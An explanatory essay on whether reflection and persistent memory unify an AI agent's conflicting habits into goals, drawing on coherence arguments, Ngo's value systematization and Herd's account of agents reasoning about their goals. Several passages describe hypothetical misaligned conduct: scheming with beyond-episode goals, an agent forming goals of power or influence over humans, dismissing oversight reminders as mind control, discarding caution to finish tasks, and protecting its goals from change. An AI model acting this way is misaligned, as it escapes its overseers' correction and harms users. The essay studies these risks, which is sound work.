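# Does reflection turn an AI agent's inconsistent habits into a single set of goals?

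## What reflection is, and the two views of what it does

A language model agent is a computer program that carries out tasks in many steps using a large language model, which is a neural network that has learned to continue text. The program gives the model a description of the situation, the model outputs an action (a command to run, an edit to a file, a message to the user), and the program performs the action and feeds back the result. Coding assistants that work directly on a programmer's files are one example. Many agents now keep notes from one task to the next, and some of these notes are about the agent's own behaviour. In this report, reflection means a general conclusion that an agent draws from its own past behaviour and keeps in writing for later use.

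Researchers disagree about what reflection does to an agent in the long run. Training tends to leave a model with many habits that sometimes conflict. On one view, an agent that keeps rereading and rewriting accounts of itself will eventually settle these conflicts, until a single set of goals governs what it does. On the other view, the agent writes whatever account sounds plausible at the time, so its accounts may contradict one another, and its habits do not change.

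### What an agent can remember

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed in ordinary use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the model as a stateless function that takes a prompt and returns a probability distribution over continuations, starting from scratch on every call. Apart from its weights, the model has only its context window, the text it can attend to at one time. GPT-4o's window holds 128,000 tokens (a token is about four characters), roughly the length of an ordinary novel. An agent that works for several days accumulates more text than such a window can hold.

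The simplest remedy, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits to current chatbots, is to paste the earlier conversation back into the prompt. For longer histories, software keeps text outside the model and fetches the parts that seem relevant, a step that engineers call retrieval. Persistent memory is stored text of this kind, which an agent can read in later sessions. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, put the arrangement in a formula:

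$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$$

The agent draws its action $a_t$ from a distribution that depends on the weights $\theta$, the standing instructions $I$, the current observation $o_t$ and the retrieved text $m_t$, which is a small part of the store $M$. Since $\theta$ does not change, a reflection can affect behaviour only through $m_t$. If retrieval does not return a note, the agent acts in that session as though the note did not exist.

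### The reflection loop

Suppose a coding agent has two habits. When it finds files it does not recognise, it asks the user before deleting anything. When the task is to tidy up, or when leftover files make a test fail, it deletes them and moves on. Each habit is a heuristic, a learned response that is triggered by a type of situation and serves no explicit overall goal. Perhaps training rewarded caution in some examples and speed in others. A single session usually triggers only one of the habits, so the agent rarely encounters the conflict.

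The reflection loop starts with a plain log, which has one entry for each thing that happened. On Monday the agent asked before removing an old data folder. On Wednesday it deleted fourteen generated files without saying anything. On Thursday it deleted a folder of scripts that looked unused, and the user had to restore one of them.

The next step is to summarize several episodes together. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, observes that this is rarely automatic, and that developers either prompt for it or write a rule that triggers it. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) simulates 25 agents in a world short of water. Each agent scores its new memories from 1 to 10 for importance and reflects when the scores add up to a threshold. With the threshold at 40, five of the 25 agents rewrote their self-descriptions within a short run; at 150, one did. Each setting was run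 only once, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a commercial version called "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions. Anthropic says it finds patterns, such as recurring mistakes, that a single agent cannot see on its own. For the coding agent, this summary is the first time that Monday's caution and Thursday's haste appear in the same context window.

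The agent then writes a general statement. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on three separate days, and an agent may conclude that the user prefers day before month. The coding agent's statement is about itself, and it goes into a file titled "How I work". Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, lists four kinds of notes that the agent saves, none of them about its own character: notes about the user, about corrections and approved approaches, about the project, and about where to find outside information. In contrast, each MicroVerse agent keeps an editable profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, along with a fixed copy of the original, and sees both when it decides whether to revise the profile.

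Later the software retrieves the note. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of its notes index, or the first 25 kilobytes, at the start of every conversation, and opens longer notes when needed. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), the software adds the agent's own earlier text to its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a task. The text appears under a heading such as "Behavioral Patterns" or "Avoidance Rules", with a request to treat it as guidance.

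Finally the agent acts, and the action goes into the next log. Du stresses that this creates a feedback loop in which an agent's actions determine what it writes down and its notes shape what it does next, so one bad entry can spoil many later steps. Two 2023 systems made the pattern well known. Generative Agents is a simulated town whose characters reflect on what they have seen, and Reflexion has agents write critiques of their own attempts.

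A consistent note at the end of this process is weak evidence that the agent has reconciled anything. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that agents' memory stores gather duplicates and contradictions over many sessions, and that the dreaming process replaces contradicted entries with the latest value. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) reproduces the prompt for LangMem, a memory system, which also has later memories replace earlier ones that they contradict. If Thursday's session came last, "I delete without asking" could replace the conflicting rule just because it is newer, and the store would contain no reason for preferring it.

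### Coherence and goal-directedness

Coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one set of aims. The word covers several properties, and an agent can have some of them without the others.

Coherence across runs means making the same choice each time the same case comes up. If the coding agent gets the same files and the same request ten times, and asks before deleting in six runs but deletes without asking in four, it lacks coherence across runs. Coherence across situations means treating different cases alike when a single set of aims would treat them alike. Suppose the agent always asks before deleting a folder named "archive" and always deletes a folder named "old" without asking, although each holds the only copy of somebody's work. The agent is then coherent across runs, but its choices do not fit a single aim of protecting that work.

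An agent's stated preferences are the answers it gives when offered a choice between described outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether such preferences are coherent in *Incoherent Values?*. A person who would rather have a small pay rise than an extra week's holiday should also prefer a large pay rise to that week. The researchers built 100 "ladders" on this principle, each a statement in seven versions from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, twenty times each. A coherent model should choose the statement at least as often with each step up the ladder. The smallest GPT-5.4 model met this standard in 25.3% of cases when it answered at once and in 58.2% when it reasoned first; for the full-sized model the figures were 41.3% and 58.6%. The test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, but the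 results still show a good deal of inconsistency in capable models. Reasoning before an answer is not reflection in the sense used here, because nothing carries over to the next question.

An agent may state consistent preferences but act against them. For example, it might rank "no lost work" above "speed" every time someone asks, yet keep deleting the scripts. Ng and colleagues warn that a model's self-description, behaviour and underlying preferences may differ, so they treat a rewritten profile only as a change in the profile.

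Goal-directedness is separate from coherence. An agent is goal-directed when it chooses actions because they bring about an outcome, and adapts when obstacles arise. An agent that refuses every request and says it prefers to refuse is coherent across runs and situations, and its behavior matches its stated preferences, but it pursues no outcome. An agent could also be goal-directed without being coherent, for example by working inventively towards one outcome on Monday and an incompatible one on Tuesday.

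Suppose the coding agent's user has gone home and cannot answer a question about deleting files. An agent that only follows the rule "ask first" stops and waits. An agent whose goal is that nobody loses work might copy the files to a safe place and continue. So a note that made the agent always ask would make it more coherent but not more goal-directed.

### The note that each view predicts

According to the consolidation claim, repeated reflection merges an agent's conflicting heuristics into unified aims that then govern its behaviour. This requires more than consistency. (Du and other writers on memory use "consolidate" more loosely, for turning any set of episodes into a general fact.) If the claim is right, the coding agent reviews its week of logs and writes something like this: "I ask before deleting anything the user could not get back. When a command can regenerate the files, I remove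 them without asking. What matters is that nobody loses work." The agent now treats both old habits as cases of one concern, which Richard Ngo calls value systematization when it happens to values. The following week, the agent asks before overwriting a configuration file, a case that neither habit covered, because the old contents might be gone for good. Its later notes refine the sentence about lost work and do not replace it.

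There are serious reasons to expect reflection to turn an agent's inconsistent habits into a single set of goals. Luo and colleagues describe drawing rules from many episodes as compression, in which the rules should be far shorter than the logs and still apply to them. A reason that accounts for many exceptions is shorter than a list of them, so an agent under pressure to write briefly has some incentive to write reasons. An agent that follows its note then produces new logs that agree with it, which reinforces the reason. Pressure also comes from outside the agent. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, argue that longer tasks reward stable responses to setbacks, that other agents need a predictable partner to plan around, and that developers already train models directly for self-consistency. Their argument is a forecast, and they grant that present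 models do not keep a stable persona over long sessions. Their suggestion that coherence improves with scale also fits poorly with the results of Ajayi and colleagues, in which the mid-sized GPT-5.4 model outperformed the full-sized one with and without reasoning.

The shallow-reflection view holds that an agent's reflections are locally plausible but neither agree with one another nor unify its behaviour. For example, after a week of delicate jobs the agent would write, "I am a careful collaborator and always confirm before destructive actions." After a week of tidying it would write, "I work efficiently and do not interrupt users with needless questions." Each note fairly describes the sessions the agent has just reread. With both in memory, the agent would keep asking about unfamiliar files and deleting leftovers as before, and could quote a note to support either habit.

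*Foom & Doom 2* argues that a present-day language model almost always produces a given piece of text because humans would produce it in similar circumstances, not because the text is a step in the model's own plan. When asked how it works, such a model writes what a thoughtful worker would write in reply. That answer need not describe what the model actually does, or match the answer it gave last month. Stored text also has limited influence over trained habits. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that the agent treats its notes as context, not as enforced configuration, and that it may pick arbitrarily between contradictory instructions in the files users write. Luo and colleagues find that the memories reflection produces are often fragmented and tied to their original context. Repeated summarizing also loses rare details, so an aim that depends on one such detail would not last long.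 In an example of Du's, the instruction never to call the production database directly survives one round of compression but is gone by the third, and the agent then calls the database.

Reflection can be shallow and still affect behaviour. *Honest Lying* (2026) reports that Reflexion agents wrote confident but false diagnoses of their failures, stored them, and kept acting on them against the evidence of the task. In some environments the agents did worse with this memory than without it. Defenders of the shallow view should accept that notes can clearly change behaviour, but they deny that notes move it towards one set of aims.

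Even where an agent's behavior does become more uniform, the cause may be ordinary instruction-following. A user who typed "always ask before deleting" into the same file might get the same result without any reflection. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment that replaced an agent's cautious self-description with a decisive one, let the agent gather memories from users who rewarded speed, and then restored the cautious text. The agent stayed decisive. Its memories had changed its behavior in a lasting way, which counts against the view that stored text has no effect, but the self-description at the top of the file did not control what the agent did.

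### Why the answer matters

The dispute matters for safety mainly because of scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goals. Scheming needs a beyond-episode goal, an aim about what happens after the current task or session ends. An agent that cares only about its current task has little to gain from behaving well now in order to act freely later. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that training could give highly capable systems goals that conflict with human interests and reach beyond the situations they were trained on. But training may leave a model with only scattered habits, in which case there is no such goal for pre-release tests to find. If the consolidation claim holds, an agent could still form one later from its own notes, and a test of the weights alone would miss it. If reflections are shallow, the habits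 present at release stay roughly as they are, and overseers can concentrate on those and on bad entries in memory. A unified aim might be welcome, such as "nobody loses work". But the same week of logs could also yield "never leave a task unfinished", and for an agent with that aim, having to ask permission is an obstacle.

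## Why an agent might repair its inconsistencies

The consolidation claim needs a reason why a coding agent with conflicting habits would not just keep them. The best-known reason comes from decision theory and applies to anything that prefers some outcomes to others. Inconsistent preferences can leave an agent with less of what it wants, so an agent that notices this has a motive to remove the inconsistency.

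### The money pump

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a reference page from a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the standard illustration using fruit. An agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. It starts with an apple and five dollars, and will pay ten cents to swap any fruit for one it prefers. A trader offers a quince for the apple, then a pear for the quince, then an apple for the pear. The agent accepts each offer, and after three swaps it has its apple back and $4.70. The trader repeats the offers, and after sixteen rounds in total the agent has 20 cents left, which it spends on a swap to the quince and another to the pear. It now has no money and holds a pear, which it likes less than the apple it started with.

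No set of scores fits these preferences. If $u$ is the value the agent puts on each fruit, it would need

$$u(\text{apple}) > u(\text{pear}) > u(\text{quince}) > u(\text{apple})$$

which makes the apple worth more than itself. An agent with consistent scores can instead maximize expected utility. For each action, it multiplies the score of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total. Coherence arguments, the family of proofs to which the money pump belongs, conclude that an agent whose preferences do not fit this rule is open to some series of choices that leaves it worse off for nothing. An agent that avoids every such loss must be maximizing expected utility.

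An inconsistent agent will not necessarily change. Perhaps nobody ever offers it the trades. Even if somebody does, the agent will repair itself without outside help only if four conditions hold, according to AI Impacts. It has to detect the inconsistency, which may be a relation among many preferences that it cannot easily inspect. The likely loss has to be large enough to deserve attention. The agent has to treat the loss as a reason to change its preferences, when it could equally conclude that losing the money was fine because every swap was an improvement. And it has to be able to alter its own preferences.

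### Shah's objection and Grace's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that coherence arguments show anything about how an advanced AI will behave. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) sets out his objection before answering it. The objection is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A creature that twitches at random on the ground perfectly maximizes a function that gives 1 to whatever it in fact does in each exact situation and 0 to everything else. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been money-pumped, because the traveller wanted the trip. The agent with the fruit might likewise enjoy going round in circles. So even a proof that every advanced AI will be coherent would not rule out any behaviour, and it could hardly show that such an AI will pursue goals in the sense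 that worries people.

Grace answers that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, since it could make some behaviours much more likely than others. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on what the agent actually wants, not on how an observer could redescribe it. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. One can invent a utility function for which these choices are ideal. But if the program really prefers its user to have a gym, a better gym and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, then it is paying $6 for less than it had at $5, and has a reason of its own to change. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the rest and the other unable to agree on whether to drive to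 the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their disagreement and drive off.

Grace then argues that repair tends to make an agent more goal-directed as well as more coherent. She expects a repaired agent to be much like its old self, but with less internal conflict. If it used to be indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as a wish to ride a dolphin. It will also waste less. A company that rotates among three chief executives, one expanding into textiles and the next cutting everything outside the core business, gets less done than it would under any one of them.

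She offers these as plausible hypotheses, and they depend on where the agent starts. An agent that already wants money or clicks may well come out of the process better at pursuing them. But the coding agent's conflict is between two ways of acting, and the rule "always ask" would end it without making the agent more goal-directed.

In the comments under the post, Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target. He accepted that an agent that cares about things, and fairly simple things, has reason to become coherent. He rejected the inference from "this system is very intelligent" to "this system cares about things", and he thought it questionable at best that GPT-3, then a leading language model, cared about anything. Grace settled most of the dispute by distinguishing two senses of having goals. A system weakly has goals if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes, and strongly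 has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence arguments apply to the move from weak to strong goals, and Shah agreed that they make sense there. Neither claimed to know how strong the effect is. Grace thought the pull might be substantial as soon as a system has any goals, or might stay weak until the system is already close to maximally goal-directed. Agents that have since learned to finish long tasks are more likely than GPT-3 to have weak goals, but their capability alone is not enough to show that they care about anything.

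Richard Ngo, whose own theory comes up below, objected in the same comments that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximizer. He compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when the points run out. People do die of too much damage, and one could prove theorems about health points, but the concept would mislead anyone who tried to design an artificial liver with as many points as possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, argued that if doctors could use a single number to decide whom to treat first, that would be a real advance, even with "damage" left undefined. Ngo agreed that the number would be useful for triage, but he objected to using utilities to reason about how an agent works inside. His objection applies here because whether an agent's notes can merge its habits depends on how the agent works inside.

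Another commenter pointed out that an agent can often escape a particular money pump with a simple workaround. The agent with the fruit could adopt the rule "never take back a fruit I have traded away". This would stop its losses but leave its circular preferences in place, with less pressure to fix them. Reflection makes such workarounds easy. After Thursday's mishap, the coding agent could write "do not delete folders of scripts" and change nothing else.

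### Whether a language model agent pays the price

For the coding agent, reflection might make the most difference to AI Impacts' first condition, because reviewing the week's logs gives the agent a chance to recognise that its caution on Monday and its haste on Thursday were answers to the same question.

The condition about losses is harder to meet. When the agent deleted the scripts, the user lost time restoring them, but the agent lost something only if it wanted the user's work to be safe, or wanted something else that the deletion damaged. Similarly, losses that build up over a week matter only to an agent that cares how the week goes. If each session's agent cares only about its current task, Monday's agent has no stake in Thursday's results. So the money pump gives an agent a motive to unify its behaviour across sessions only if the agent already has something like a beyond-episode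 goal, which is what the consolidation claim is meant to establish.

The harm from inconsistent preferences is easier to see within a single long task. An agent might split a large file in two because it favours short files, then merge the halves because it favours few files, then split them again. Each reversal uses time and computation that the task needed, and all the reversals are in one context window. Researchers can test for cycles in a model's stated preferences, but a cycle does no harm until someone exploits it or a task leads the agent to act on it.

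The agent's power to alter its preferences is limited too, because its weights stay fixed and it can only edit text. Other parties have more power over it. Besides self-repair, Grace names two ways inconsistency creates pressure toward coherence. The processes that produce an agent may select for coherence, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. A developer who reads complaints about deleted scripts can retrain the model or add a line to its standing instructions. Grace notes that outside pressure applies even to an agent with no internal conflict. Suppose an AI consistently values red balls more highly on Tuesdays, and one Tuesday buys a ball for $15 that its owner had refused at $13. The AI has no reason to reform, but it and its owner have together wasted money, so the owner has good reason to reform it. Agents may therefore become more consistent from one release to the next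 without any reflection.

### Ngo's account of value systematization

The money pump puts pressure on an agent only through a loss, but Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a pressure that needs only a preference for simplicity. In value systematization, an agent comes to treat its existing values as instances of some simpler value with a wider reach. Ngo models this on how beliefs change in science. Physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and evolutionary theory explained many facts about animal behaviour as examples of traits that increase fitness. He also compares it with grokking, and his shortest summary of the idea is "grokking values". In grokking, a neural network that seems to have stopped improving continues to train and then becomes much better at new cases. The usual explanation is that training favours simple solutions.

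Simplicity competes with fit to the data when an agent revises its beliefs. When it revises its values, simplicity competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, which means keeping the values and goals one already has. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who begin with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. That goal covers many of those intuitions but requires giving up others. In milder cases, people keep more of their original values. Someone who dislikes many particular harms to nature may come to think of themselves as an environmentalist, and a child who loves winning games may grow into an adult who wants large achievements.

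Ngo expects training to give advanced AIs a mixture of values, some that users approve of, such as obedience and honesty, and some that trainers reward by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy. He fears that the AI will then simplify the mixture in a direction people would not choose. An AI that values emotional connection with humans and appearing trustworthy might systematize these into the goal of gaining influence over humans. Valuing curiosity, access to tools and the stockpiling of resources might become the goal of gaining power over the world. He also gives benign cases, such as human morality and cooperation with other AIs, which might become benevolence towards other agents.

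The broad scope arises because a value that has to cover many old cases will usually cover new ones too. Ngo gives a second reason when he discusses AIs that come to value high reward. High reward is clearly defined during training but has no definite meaning afterwards, when nobody is handing out rewards. If the AI continues to systematize, it should move towards values that make sense in every setting, and he thinks those will more likely concern outcomes in the real world. The change could be hard to see from outside. An AI that was honest for its own sake might keep behaving honestly because honesty is useful, and stop when it is not.

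He also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which an agent's values become narrower. An AI that values acquiring resources may end up valuing money if it is then trained only in environments where money is the sole resource. Training could also remove a value that seldom affects what the AI does, which Ngo thinks might counteract hidden misaligned goals.

Most of the simplifying forces that Ngo lists act on a model's weights during training. These are the bias of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) towards simple solutions and the techniques that developers use to strengthen that bias. They don't act on a deployed agent that writes notes but has fixed weights. Ngo allows that a model might also reason directly about which new values would best cover its old ones, but in his account the conclusions pass into the weights through further training. If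 the weights are fixed, the conclusions stay in a file. The agent's trained habits then stay the same, even though it can easily replace all its written values.

A commenter asked Ngo to separate explicit from implicit systematization. Someone whose two moral rules clash can systematize explicitly by working out a general procedure for such clashes. Or they can go by feel, let each decision become a precedent, and end up with rules full of special cases. The commenter compares this implicit kind to chess expertise, which becomes finer-grained and harder to state with practice. Ngo makes a related distinction between low-level systematization, such as forming the concept of a cat from a dozen cats, and high-level systematization. An agent that writes "what matters is that nobody loses work" has systematized explicitly, and Seth Herd, another writer on alignment, bases his account of language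 model agents on deliberate reasoning about goals. An agent that collects forty notes on which folders it may delete is closer to systematizing implicitly. Its choices might become quite consistent without any simpler aim behind them.

### Whether anything drives an agent to systematize

The strongest objection in the comments on Ngo's post is that an agent would have no motive to replace its values with a simpler one. Suppose it values X, Y and Z, and notices that a simpler value W would generate all three. Noticing this gives it no reason to care about W instead. At most, it will use W as a shortcut when it has to plan quickly, and check occasionally that it is still serving X, Y and Z. It would replace them only if its drive to systematize were itself a value, strong enough to overrule coalitions of the others, and the commenter sees no reason to expect such a drive. A preference for simplicity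 would also need some limit, because the simplest set of values is an empty one.

Ngo replied that the old values are often not well enough defined to keep. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms suited their environments, and the theory of evolution replaced that idea with a better one. Likewise, a person with two conflicting moral rules has no procedure for resolving the conflict until they systematize, and may not know exactly what counts as lying. He thinks it reasonable to assume that highly capable minds will find and correct the parts of their thinking that do not make sense. The commenter answered that people with conflicting rules still act, after some hesitation.

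The commenter explains human cases by saying that people reason with the shortcut for so long that they forget it was a shortcut, which an ideal agent would never do. Ngo agreed that this was probably part of the story. The explanation fits an agent with notes fairly well. If the agent condenses its logs into "nobody loses work" and the software then discards the logs, the agent can no longer look back at X, Y and Z. It would have adopted a simpler aim by losing information, without any drive to systematize. It could adopt a bad summary the same way, just as Du's agent lost its instruction about the production database.

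Another objection is that when two values conflict, most people go with whichever feels stronger at the time and leave the conflict unresolved. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why people who do not believe in objective moral truth shouldn't just stop systematizing when it becomes uncomfortable. He is dissatisfied with the answer that they have a brute preference about the structure of their values. Ngo concedes much of this. He notes that people rarely feel any urge to systematize their taste in food, and he expects AIs may systematize less than humans do because larger networks have less need to economize.

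The urge may also be partly cultural. A commenter on the post cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people to judge stories about harmless but repellent acts, such as a family eating its dog. Students at the University of Pennsylvania readily gave reasons for their judgments, whereas working-class adults interviewed a few blocks away often could not see why a reason was needed. A language model has learned from much writing by people who give reasons, so it may well write systematic accounts of its conduct whether or not the conduct is systematic.

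One reader of Ngo's post made a similar point about people, saying that many self-described hardcore utilitarians seem to have a somewhat confused verbal part that fights with their other parts and sometimes suppresses them. Another reader argued that a simplified list of a person's values only describes those values, and that writing it leaves them unchanged. Someone who follows the list against their values will probably feel bad about it. These are personal impressions without data, but they describe the gap that the shallow-reflection view expects between an agent's notes and its habits.

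### Values that belong to contexts

In *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), the pseudonymous writer DragonGod disputes the assumption, shared by both sides so far, that conflicting values are a fault. DragonGod calls a system strongly coherent if it has immutable final goals, or more exactly if its decisions are well described as maximizing the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. Humans and other animals do not behave like this. Fear, play, friendship and love arose because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, but people value them for themselves, and how much each one influences people depends on the setting. DragonGod draws on shard theory, in which values are contextual influences on decisions that reinforcement strengthens or weakens, and suspects that strong coherence is unnatural for any intelligent system. DragonGod describes the essay as low-confidence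 speculation.

The difference is easy to put in symbols. Let an agent score a state $s$ in a context $c$ as

$$U_c(s) = \sum_i w_i(c)\, u_i(s)$$

where each $u_i$ is one of its values and $w_i(c)$ is the weight of that value in that context. Strong coherence requires weights that do not change with $c$. Suppose that deleting a folder scores −10 for the coding agent's caution and +6 for its speed, and that leaving the folder alone scores 0. During a delicate job, with weights of 0.7 on caution and 0.3 on speed, deletion scores −5.2 and the agent leaves the folder alone. During a clean-up the weights are reversed, deletion scores +1.2, and the folder goes.

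Whether this agent is incoherent depends on what it values, and the logs of its actions are consistent with two answers. If it cares about working carefully on delicate jobs and quickly on clean-ups, it resembles the AI with the Tuesday prices, and Grace accepts that such an agent faces no obvious internal pressure to change. If it cares about the folder, it is treating the same loss as serious at some times and trivial at others, and it could spend an hour on Thursday restoring what it threw away on Wednesday.

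In a related discussion, a critic of DragonGod argued that a small coherent group of an agent's parts can win out over the rest, because parts that cooperate achieve their purpose more efficiently than the others can obstruct it. DragonGod replied that no such group lasts long, because the weights shift with the context and values that cooperate in one setting may have almost no influence in the next. The critic's best answer was that humans seem to have a conscious outer loop with some power over their separate drives, though the critic admitted to having no precise evidence for it. A note that the software loads at the start of every session is present in every context, unlike a trained heuristic, so it might help a coherent group form and last. But the note won't necessarily have much influence, and in a clean-up the agent may still act on the habit that clean-ups trigger.

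Another commenter took a middle position, proposing that agents will tend to resolve explicit inconsistencies over time, at least among things they care about a great deal, and that their values will conflict less often. But they will not want to become utility maximizers in every respect, because that would mean modifying themselves against their existing preferences. On this view, the coding agent would settle on a consistent policy about deleting people's work but keep its quirks in naming files and wording messages. DragonGod warmly approved of the proposal but doubted parts of it. Another critic argued that agents with loose, contextual values can still build systems with fixed goals. DragonGod replied that nobody yet knows how to design a competent system of that kind.

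### Direction and size

Arguments from what an agent has reason to do can show the direction of a pressure, but not how strong it is or whether an agent will give way to it within a week or not at all. AI Impacts concedes that the pressure may be so weak that it is often irrelevant. Grace notes that humans have been exposed to it for hundreds of thousands of years and still fail the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers fit no single utility function. She adds that there may even have been pressure in the opposite direction, because hypocrisy can benefit social animals.

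However, the human record is a poor guide to how fast an agent might become consistent. The effect of the pressure depends on how hard repair is, and Grace points out that well-designed computers have quickly matched things that took biological and cultural evolution ages. An agent that keeps notes could repair an inconsistency by rewriting a paragraph overnight, which is about as easy as repair can get. It could therefore become consistent faster than any animal has, provided that the paragraph determines what it does next.

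## How a language model agent could settle its own goals by reasoning

Seth Herd's *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) starts from the premise that an agent working on long tasks has to keep asking what each step is for. Herd, who studied human decision-making before he turned to alignment, expects the agent to eventually ask this about its own top goal. Because the agent has a memory, its answer could last. Unlike the money pump and value systematization arguments, this one doesn't require a loss or a preference for simple values.

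### From subgoals to the top goal

Herd imagines a future agent nicknamed SuperClaude. It works roughly like a smart, focused person, remembers somewhat more than present models do, and was trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. He assumes that this training went well and that the model isn't secretly scheming when training ends, so anything that goes wrong must come from what the agent works out later.

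SuperClaude's task is to collect reviews and judge how good a product is. It splits the job into parts, such as separating real reviews from fake ones. When it finishes a part, it asks why it was doing it, so that it knows what to do next. It was doing it to compare the product with its rivals, and when it asks why again, the answer is that the user requested it. Normally it stops there and hands over the result, but it could go on to ask why it does what users request. Only some kind of label distinguishes the user's request from the other goals in the chain. Training has also taught the agent to trace subgoals back to their parent goals, because an agent that misunderstands a subgoal often wastes its work. Researchers have begun to test this habit of stepping back in existing models. Herd thinks it makes sense to expect the agent to stop at the user's request on any given occasion, but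 not to assume that it always will.

A language model agent has a practical reason to find out what its goals are, because an agent that understands its goal poorly will also pursue it poorly. Like a builder with a vague brief, it has no clear statement of its top goals to consult. They are implicit in its weights, in learned tendencies whose meaning shifts with the surrounding text. Herd accepts that questioning a goal does nothing to achieve it when the only possible result is a change of goal. For example, an agent sent to fetch coffee will not fetch it if it decides to do something else.

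Reasoning also leads the agent to consider situations that its training did not cover. People do this on a small scale, as when someone asked for five dollars wonders what they would do the next time, and the hundred times after that. They seldom ask how their values would apply if they ran the world, because the question has little bearing on their lives, but it might seem relevant to a very capable agent. Each such hypothetical is in effect a new test of how the agent's training generalizes, and nobody has checked the answers. Herd stresses that this can go badly even if the agent does not malfunction. It may generalize correctly from the examples it had, and the result is a mistake only in the sense that its developers wanted something else.

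Without memory, a strange conclusion would disappear with the session. Herd thinks that developers could train agents to avoid this kind of thought almost entirely, but that a single lapse might be enough in an agent that remembers even a little. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose an agent writes down a new view of its goals in one session out of 10,000, and that its memory store serves 10,000 sessions. The chance that this happens at least once is

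$$1-(1-p)^N = 1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

If each later session has a 1% chance of replacing the note that records the agent's conclusion, the note lasts about a hundred sessions on average. The conclusion becomes permanent only if later reflections are much less likely to overturn it than to overturn an ordinary note.

### What the agent might conclude

Herd does not claim to know what the agent would conclude. It might decide that its goal, so far as it has one, is to follow instructions, or to be helpful, harmless and honest in the way its makers intended. Either would be welcome. It might also decide that "helpfulness" means acting on whatever suggestions appear earlier in its context window, and that it can supply those itself without any humans. It might rank harmlessness above everything else and infer that it should force people to be safe. If a script keeps inserting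 reminders of the task into its reasoning, it might dismiss them as attempted mind control. Or it might adopt whatever task it is doing when it considers the question, such as writing a routine research report, and resolve to pursue that with all its resources.

One item on Herd's list is close to the consolidation claim. The agent notices that its habits imply many goals in different contexts and considers integrating them into a "meta-goal". He lists this under "something stranger" and does not present it as the likely outcome. In several other items, the agent would end up with a single aim by discarding the rest. The coding agent could conclude that its real purpose is to finish tasks and treat its caution about deletion as a leftover from training. This conclusion would make it more consistent and goal-directed without reconciling its two habits.

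Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave Herd more examples of goals that training in instruction-following might have instilled by accident. In one, about 400 shallow rules raise or lower the agent's internal sense of how good or bad things are. One rule responds to a rough match between the instruction and what the agent observes, another to signs of human approval, and another to confusion. Such an agent could follow instructions well throughout training and still have no single goal for reflection to discover.

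Herd estimates the danger by listing the plausible goals that would produce a model's observed behaviour and asking whether the intended goal is more likely than all the others combined. He does not like his answer, and he calls the method "incredibly inexact". He allows in a footnote that closer inspection of a goal might change only its nuances and exact boundaries. Human concepts are also stored in networks, and people use them without reinterpreting everything.

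A commenter on the post distinguished reasoning about a goal from changing it, a distinction that Herd's argument tends to blur. People can question whether they want to be thirsty, but they cannot decide to stop being thirsty. The commenter thinks training has built instruction-following into language models more thoroughly than evolution and upbringing have built any particular thought into people. On this view, a model might learn a poor substitute for following instructions, or interpret them too creatively, but it could not argue itself out of the tendency to follow them.

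Herd would answer that people are the wrong comparison because human brains have mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working while a person reasons. This is why a kind ten-year-old rarely becomes a sadist at twenty. Language models lack these mechanisms, and their "values" are just another kind of cognitive habit, so Herd infers that a model is freer than a person to reason itself into a new understanding of its goals. But the commenter could reply that if a model's values are habits, a new understanding changes what the model writes about itself, and that writing still has to affect the habits somehow. In an agent with fixed weights, it can do so only when the agent reads it back.

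### The phase shift

Herd also describes how an agent's conclusion about its goals might become hard to revise. He compares a present-day agent, which takes up whatever goal the user suggests, to a liquid. After a "phase shift", it would be more like a solid, with explicit beliefs about its priorities that it protects from change.

An agent's time and effort are limited, so its goals compete. Someone who wants to make paperclips and also to collect stamps must decide how to divide their time. Even if they want a fixed number of each, such as a billion paperclips and a million stamps, they must choose which to work on first, and the choice affects the odds of getting either. An agent with several open-ended goals that notices this will also notice a risk it had overlooked, which is that any of its goals could fail because it later drifts towards another. If it cares about any of them, it has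 a reason to work out which matter most and to stop the lesser ones from displacing them.

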